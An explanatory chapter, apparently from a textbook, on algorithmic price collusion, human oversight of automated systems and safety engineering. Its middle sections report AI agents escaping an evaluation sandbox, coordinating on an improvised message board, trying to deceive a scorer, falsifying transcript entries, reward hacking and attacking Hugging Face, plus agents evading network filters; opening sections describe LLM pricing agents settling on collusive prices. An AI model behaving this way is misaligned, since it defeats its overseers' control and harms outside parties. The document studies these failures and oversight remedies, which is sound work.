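After a very large number of rounds, the pricing programs in most simulations charged well above the competitive price and earned a large part of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price once. The other program cut its price in response, and the two then gradually returned to the high price.

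This response keeps prices up by making undercutting less profitable than keeping the price high. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 that week. If the rival never reacts, undercutting once earns $14 + 10 + 10 = 34$ over three weeks, compared with 30 for keeping the price high. If two weeks of low prices follow, it earns only $14 + 6 + 6 = 26$. A program that has tried undercutting often enough will have the lower figure in its table.

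It is less clear that this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in which demand and costs hardly changed, and few shops have that long. John Asker and colleagues showed in 2022 that the result also depends heavily on the learning rule. A program that updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged tends to end up with high prices, while one that also works out what it would have earned at other prices tends to end up near the competitive level. High prices may therefore come partly from poor learning, which a better program would fix, and less from a threat that each program has learned to respond to.

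The best evidence from outside the laboratory that pricing programs influence one another comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues compared profit margins before and after stations seemed to have adopted pricing software. Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. A fault in the software would have affected margins at the isolated stations too, so the pattern points to interaction between the competing stations' software. But the stations didn't announce what they used, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

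In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over just a few hundred rounds. They told each copy to seek long-run profit and never mentioned cooperation, yet prices settled above the competitive level. The models' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. For example, prices were lower when the instructions reminded the model that lower prices usually sell more goods. In another 2024 experiment, Ryan Lin and colleagues gave language models several products to sell, and the models tended to divide the market, each concentrating on a different product.

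A rival's reactions may matter less to the prices a language model sets than to those set by the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. A language model trained on text about price wars might price cautiously even against a rival that never responds, and two copies of it would do the same without influencing each other. A shop owner who chose the model's instructions would have considerable influence over the price, possibly without realising it. A regulator would have less, because competition law in most countries forbids agreements between firms, and these programs don't make any.

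### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents worked together, though no one had set them up to do so. An *agent* here is a running copy of a model that uses a computer to carry out a task. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

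OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

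In its technical report, OpenAI traces the habit to training runs in May, before the incident. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed used an internal store of software packages, which all the agents shared, to leave a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI had also trained its models to divide work among themselves with an official tool, and it thinks the improvised cooperation grew out of that training. When cooperation led to success, training reinforced it.

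The main message board of July began when an agent with an impossible task noticed on 8 July that other agents were using the same store and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to be on the board.

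Most of the joint work was an attempt to cheat the test. Within hours, the agents could produce the answers that would have earned them full marks. However, their instructions said that an answer obtained in an unintended way would fail, and after reading a paper about the test they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got there. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive a scorer that would have accepted their answers at once, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. (METR describes the agents as believing and wanting things, on the basis of their written reasoning.)

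Agents on the board could use each other's discoveries. An agent that had nearly used up its time could pass its notes to another with more time left. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from one coordinator. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would inform the rest. When one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% joined the attack, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The coordinator with the most influence over the earlier work was not among the attack's main leaders.

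### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI had the power to stop all of this at any moment. Its report shows how much its staff had noticed before they did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders find a board and connect it with an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
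| 4–6 July | Agents' traffic overloads the shared store; OpenAI finds that agents had taken it over, blocks the route they used and starts a fresh copy |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
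| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it connects them with the breach and stops the evaluation |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack a week after it had ended, and only because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Some of its staff had known of a message board since May. In its report, OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents weren't aware in early July of the board or its significance, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI had a working switch but got its information late.

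OpenAI's repair in early July wiped the old messages and closed the known route, but it failed in its purpose. The research model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so the habit of leaving notes was now in its parameters, and its copies found another way to leave them within about a day of restarting. Stopping the evaluation altogether on 20 July was much more effective, and OpenAI later also stopped all training and use of the research model.

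### Many agents or one faulty model

Most of what went wrong can be explained without interaction between agents. Over a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards by interfering with its surroundings, for example by copying a hidden answer, and OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common as training went on. The shared store didn't isolate its users from one another. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. In preliminary tests after the incident, the models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If that result holds up, an operator can change the behaviour of the whole group by changing what each agent reads at the start.

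The 1,200 agents were quite unlike 1,200 people who had to persuade one another, because nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks. METR noticed that they understood very cryptic messages at once, perhaps for that reason. Two of them independently invented the same kind of mailbox within hours. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems built on the same model may fail together, and here every copy shared one tendency from the start.

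Interaction between the agents still seems to have mattered. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One was learning what happened after an agent handed in its work, when that agent was no longer running. Communication also let one rare success spread to hundreds of agents within hours. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some system, we should expect about one success, and a shared board gives all of them access instead of only the agent that found it.

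Nobody ran the same agents without a board, though, so the size of this effect is unknown. METR also can't say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They sometimes overwrote one another's work, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. The attack had faded by then, partly because many agents had stopped early on 12 July, including all eleven main coordinators METR identified. METR couldn't establish why they stopped.

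METR's evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small tests. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential material from the text. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

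The two reports also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. If OpenAI is right, keeping answers off the internet would have removed much of the motive. If METR is right, the threat to fail cheats may have helped cause the attack, because without it the agents could have handed in their false answers on the first night.

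## Human oversight of automated systems

*Human oversight* means that a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but they acted too late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the person as "in the loop" if they approve every decision, "on the loop" if they step in when something looks wrong, and "over the loop" if they set the aims and review the overall results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of 86 deployed systems depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

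### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system reduces risk only if that person meets four conditions, all four of which are necessary.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When the estimated risk is high, the doctor on duty gets an alert and decides whether to start treatment.

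The doctor needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the software has already sent the prescription to the ward, and the nurse gives the drug whether or not the doctor clicks "dismiss". The doctor then lacks causal power, however well informed, alert and conscientious they may be. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option.

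*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. A doctor who sees only "risk: 83%", without the patient's temperature or blood results, can cancel any treatment but can't tell which ones to cancel. A doctor who sees only the alerts also can't notice a patient the model has missed.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model raises 100 alerts, of which 16 are correct. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 84 times out of 100. After a few weeks, the doctor's mind wanders and the doctor dismisses a true alert along with the false ones, even though the button works and the screen shows everything the doctor needs. Checking can also be tiring. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists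 and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how a model had marked 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Finally, the doctor needs *fitting intentions*, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. A hospital might require a written report for every alert that a doctor overrides, but none for those the doctor accepts. A doctor who can see that an alert is wrong and knows how to cancel it may then let it stand to avoid the paperwork. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can have this side effect.

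The first two conditions correspond to influence and the knowledge needed to use it. The other two don't arise for a thermostat, which can't get bored or resent paperwork. Because oversight needs all four, small weaknesses add up. If each condition holds on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, all four hold together on only about 66%. (Tiredness tends to damage several at once, so in practice the failures would overlap and the figure would be somewhat higher.)

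Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, a doctor whose button doesn't work isn't responsible for how the model affects patients, even if the job description includes that responsibility.

### Tracking and tracing

An older idea, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and there is still no agreed definition. The best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), proposes two necessary conditions.

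The first is *tracking*. The system must respond, across a suitable range of circumstances, to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of failure is a model that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it had, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A sepsis model could fail similarly if it learned to raise an alert whenever a nurse had ordered a certain blood test. Nurses order the test when they are worried, so the model would look accurate on past records but miss the patient nobody was worried about.

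The second condition, *tracing*, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. The responsible person also needn't be the one at the controls. If the doctor on duty is too exhausted to think, responsibility may trace back to the manager who wrote the rota.

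The two accounts can disagree about the same system because the four conditions apply to the person overseeing it, while tracking and tracing apply to the whole chain. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system may give commands too fast for the pilot to judge, yet still be under meaningful human control if its designers understood it and it responds to the right things. Conversely, an excellent doctor can catch a model's mistakes one at a time even though the model tracks the wrong things. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* adds that engineers usually define control by the causal link between controller and system, whereas tracking concerns how closely the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons.

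The two accounts also differ on bad motives. For Sterz and colleagues, a racist who overrides a university's admissions system to keep out certain applicants is an ineffective overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

The four conditions are easier to check than tracking, because a hospital can press the button and see what happens. Tracking depends on how the system would behave in situations that may never have come up. A few tests can be badly misleading, as with the fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when a question resembled their training data. But checking only the doctors would not reveal that the model was following the nurses.

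### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines tend to lose the abilities they need for the job. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever couldn't be automated. This usually includes the hardest part, which is noticing that the machine has failed and taking over.

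People need practice to take over from an automated system, and automation deprives them of it. Doctors who spent years looking for sepsis at the bedside will judge automated sepsis alerts well at first, but those who train with the alerts from the start may seldom have made the diagnosis unaided. Bainbridge observed that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors won't have. She also cited research showing that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If a machine is used because it makes better decisions than people, its supervisor can't check those decisions simply by making the same decisions themselves.

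The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their supervisors get the least practice. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control or, failing that, practice on simulators.

Her paper makes an argument about how the supervisor's job works but doesn't estimate how much harm results. Commercial flying became far safer while cockpits became more automated, so the loss of skill can be worth accepting. But because of that loss, an operator can't assume that someone who was a good backup when the system was new will still be one ten years later.

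Programmers now face a version of the same problem with *coding agents*, models that write and test software with little help. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty. They then asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

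### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

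| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a model's estimate. The model improved their results overall, but pathologists gave up a correct estimate for the model's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something and then received AI advice. The rate of switching to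 a wrong answer was 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates measure changes from right to wrong or towards wrong advice, so they aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' accuracy on misleading cases.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, who had error-free advice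 from the same model. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measures the effect of errors in that advice and can't show whether doctors would do better without it. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Better information at the moment of decision did help in a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of six recommendations again contained errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. In the terms of Sterz's team, the lights improved epistemic access. But the doctors now depended on four models instead of one,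 and the lights would not warn them of an error that all four made.

Oversight can also work well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists usually caught the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The true rate of hallucinations may be higher, because the 6.5% includes only those the cardiologists reported.

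The rates in these experiments probably differ from those in ordinary work. Between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong in the mammogram study and the two trials with ChatGPT, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong so often. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but people might well catch a smaller share of them because they would have less reason for suspicion.

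### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

Even a careful overseer may lower performance by overruling a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{s},$$

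where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores of the two groups and $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within groups. If scores typically vary by 10 points, $g = -0.23$ means a loss of 2.3 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with almost entirely new studies.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
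| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two did better still alone. The results varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger ($g = 0.46$), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$). Pairs also did worse on decisions ($g = -0.27$) than on tasks such as writing or drawing ($g = 0.19$, which could be due to chance).

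Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that suggests why. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate model for both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the model's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on reviews and 95% on birds. A person who always knew which judgement to trust would reach those figures. The pairs came close on birds but did worse than the model alone on reviews, presumably because people who can't recognize a fake review also can't tell when the model is wrong about one. This is a problem for human oversight, which people most often propose for systems that outperform them.

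One exception is the rheumatology trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a model's help diagnosed more accurately than either the model or students working alone. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided up the work, though it can't show that the division was the cause. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for that analysis, and researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so its figures may change.

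A more serious limit is that these studies measure average performance. A hospital may reasonably accept slightly lower average performance from a doctor who prevents one disastrous error a year, and few experiments are long enough to include such an error. The choice of what to review also affects how much people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

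### Choice, knowledge and felt responsibility

If people make worse choices than a machine, a designer may be tempted to restrict their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people in *Don't blame me*. In their study, 274 people watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Participants then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated support system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it never removed the right action. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

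Participants with only one available action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable about the situation and less of a cause of the crash than those with a choice. The number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in felt responsibility, 21% in felt causation and 7% in felt knowledge. (Each share is the reported test statistic divided by one less than the number of participants, and refers to variation in ranks.) Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions.

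Decisions were significantly more accurate only when participants had one action left. Cutting the options from six to two didn't measurably help, so in this task safety improved only when participants had no real choice. They could still reject the remaining action, but they rarely did, and rejecting it wouldn't have saved the drone.

Feeling responsible is a poor sign of having control. In the final video, participants with six buttons were no more able to prevent the crash than those with one, but they felt more responsible, though some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. A designer could exploit this by adding useless buttons to make an overseer feel in charge. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, so professionals might judge their own responsibility differently.

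### Fine adjustment and stopping

Dismissing one alert, or changing the score at which the model raises one, is a fine adjustment that takes detailed knowledge, because the doctor has to tell good alerts from bad ones. Switching the model off is a coarse intervention that takes much less knowledge, because the operator only has to know that leaving it on would be worse.

AI companies made several coarse interventions in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments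 for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, which covered training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

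These interventions worked as ways to stop a system. A paused training run doesn't change a model, and the public can't misuse a model the company hasn't released. OpenAI didn't need to know exactly why its agents had misbehaved to stop them, but stopping a system doesn't repair it. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its agents was evading a filter in training.

The companies were also mostly stopping work that outsiders didn't yet depend on. Let $p$ be the probability that a system is about to cause a serious loss $L$, and let $C$ be the cost of stopping it. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile on average when

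$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

In the sepsis model's first month, nurses still make their usual rounds, so switching the model off does little harm. If $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 100, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify switching it off. Suppose that five years later the hospital has cut the night rounds because the model monitors the patients. The off switch works as well as before, but if $C$ is now 20 and $L$ is still 100, the doctor should wait until the suspicion reaches 20%, which may be too late for some patients.

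Being able to stop a system easily is useless to people who don't know they need to. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it in September to the government, which controlled the portal. Officials could presumably have closed the portal at any time, but for roughly three months they had no reason to. Splitting the four conditions between people works only if those people communicate promptly.

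### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

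- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

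Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The last two items concern causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation concern epistemic access. The list hardly covers intentions, since the law regulates what people do. They criticise the list for mixing concrete demands, such as the stop button, with vague ones, and for not requiring the overseer to understand the system's inputs.

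Judging by the experiments, the duty on automation bias looks weakest. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, but their scores still fell when the advice was wrong. A provider could probably satisfy the duty with a warning in the manual, which would help patients much less than showing doctors which alerts are doubtful.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (National Law Review, July 2026). The sepsis model would probably fall under the later date.

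## Steering without detailed prediction

Many of the difficulties described so far concern prediction, but reliable control often needs very little of it. A thermostat works without a weather forecast, and its designer doesn't have to know the gain precisely. If the gain is 19 instead of the expected 9, a cold snap that would have lowered the temperature by 10 degrees without the thermostat lowers it by 0.5 degrees instead of 1, and the room is comfortable either way. But the thermometer has to work, and the boiler has to be powerful enough.

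A room's temperature is easy to control because it drifts slowly. An operator can also hold the chaotic lake steady, even though it is among the hardest systems to forecast.

### Balancing a chaotic system

With $r = 4$, a population at exactly 0.75 of the lake's capacity would stay there, since $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. But the fish never stay near that level for long, because any gap between the population and 0.75 roughly doubles each year and changes sign. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, pointed out that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles of this kind and eventually comes close to any one of them. An operator can pick one, wait until the system comes near it, and keep the system there with small pushes.

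Let $\delta_n$ be the gap in year $n$, and let $p_n$ be a small change that the operator makes to $r$ for that year. Near the target,

$$\delta_{n+1} \approx -2\,\delta_n + 0.1875\,p_n.$$

Setting $p_n = 10.7\,\delta_n$ makes the right-hand side almost zero. If the operator can change $r$ by at most 0.1, this works only when the population is within about 0.009 of the target. For example, an undisturbed population starting at 0.756 would go to 0.738, 0.774 and 0.700 over the next three years, and reach 0.994 in the sixth. Raising $r$ by 0.064 for one year brings it to 0.7497 instead, and the later changes to $r$ are tiny.

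The operator never looks more than a year ahead. Ott and colleagues also showed how to estimate the target and the two numbers in the equation from past measurements, without knowing the rule that governs the system. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system at will between a one-step and a two-step cycle.

The operator may have to wait a long time before using the method, because the lake's population comes within range of the target only about once in 145 years. Halving the largest allowed push doubles the wait. A laser that repeats its cycle a million times a second would complete 145 cycles in less than a millisecond. Ott and colleagues found that small random shocks do no harm, but an occasional large one knocks the system out of range, and the operator has to wait again. The choice of targets is also limited. Small pushes can hold the population at 0.75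 but not at 0.6, which would require lowering $r$ to 2.5.

Within those limits, Ott and colleagues regard chaos as an advantage, because small pushes can select any of many different behaviours. In a stable system, the same pushes would only slightly change the one behaviour it has. Being unable to forecast a system is therefore weaker evidence that nobody can control it. But the operator still needs to measure the system every cycle and have a push that has the intended effect.

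### Limiting the damage from surprises

People who run hospitals or software services mostly try to arrange the system so that unexpected events do little damage. Few of them look for an unstable state and try to keep the system there.

The surest way to prevent harm without detailed prediction is to make the harmful state impossible to reach. In *Safety-III*, the engineer Nancy Leveson discusses hospital staff who connect a tube for food, oxygen or medication to the wrong line. If the manufacturer gives each kind of tube a different connector, the wrong one won't fit, and nobody has to predict which nurse will be tired. Leveson prefers this to rules that make the mistake less likely, and she ranks detecting and reversing the mistake before it does harm third. Aircraft builders do the same with wiring. Different connectors cost more than universal ones, and they prevent only mistakes that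 somebody has thought of.

Where nobody can build a barrier, the operator needs a limit set early enough to leave room to act. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs $30^2/(2 \times 8) \approx 56$ metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. In mathematics, the *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within bounds. To stay inside it, the driver needs to know the car's speed, its distance from the wall and the strength of its brakes, but not where the road leads after that.

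Modular design cuts the links between parts, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. If each server that fails overloads 0.9 others on average, one failure leads to about ten in all. Halving the number of links, so that each failure causes only 0.45 others, reduces the total to 1.8, whichever server fails first. The benefit disappears if the modules share a hidden part. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of a faulty update to a security program, which disrupted transport and financial markets. This was CrowdStrike's update of July 2024. (Kroll and colleagues write that it stopped "a large fraction of the world's computers", but Microsoft's estimate was 8.5 million, less than 1% of Windows machines.)

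Spare capacity has the same weakness. If three pumps each fail on one day in 100, independently of one another, all three fail together on one day in a million. But if a power cut also stops all of them on one day in 1,000, they fail together about a thousand times as often. Backups also need maintenance, which is easy to neglect while nothing goes wrong. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that economic pressure led the operators of the Bhopal chemical plant to turn off protective equipment, including the refrigeration.

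Trading halts give buyers time to find out whether a falling price reflects news or only automated selling. Prices began to recover after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, but that is one episode, and the buyers might have come back anyway. Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

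A staged release gives a new version to a few users first and restores the old one if something goes wrong. A test of 800 answers will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000. But if a service that gives ten million answers a day releases the new version to 1% of its users, there should be about ten failures on the first day, compared with 1,000 in a full release. This only works if somebody recognises the failures and restoring the old version undoes the harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. A small release also can't reveal effects that appear only when everybody uses the product, such as how politicians respond to a new feed.

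An operator who doesn't know which of several futures is likely can still choose a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. In this invented example, a coastal town compares total costs, in millions, for two possible changes in sea level.

| Choice | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| High wall now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Low wall that can be raised later | 14 | 34 | 14 |

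*Regret* is the difference between the cost of a choice and the cost of the best choice for that future. The low wall's regret is at most 14 in either future, although it is the best choice in neither, and the town can work this out without assigning a probability to either future. The town must measure the sea and raise the wall in time. It must also have listed the right futures, since neither sea wall would stop a flood from the river behind the town. The evidence for such policies is thin because each town gets only one future and can't find out how the other choices would have turned out.

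### Safety as a property of the whole

Leveson thinks engineers concentrate too much on parts that break. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, a protective system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

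The protective devices all worked as designed. The operators had no training in restarting the plant and couldn't see how fast the temperature was rising. They turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Years earlier, tests had shown that the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a program, a worker or a manager, acts on a model of the system's state, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents happen when the model is wrong, the feedback is late or missing, or the available actions can't keep the system within safe limits. Analysts using her method, STPA, first list the losses that people want to avoid and the states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, and ask how each control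 action could be unsafe and why the controller might take it anyway. They don't need to estimate the probability of each failure.

The method still requires imagination. Analysts at Moerdijk might have shared the general belief about the catalyst. Leveson worked out what had gone wrong after the explosion, with the hindsight that Dörner and Güss warn about. She recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design and continuing to check them. For example, an alarm that went off whenever the supplier changed the catalyst would not have required anyone to predict the explosion.

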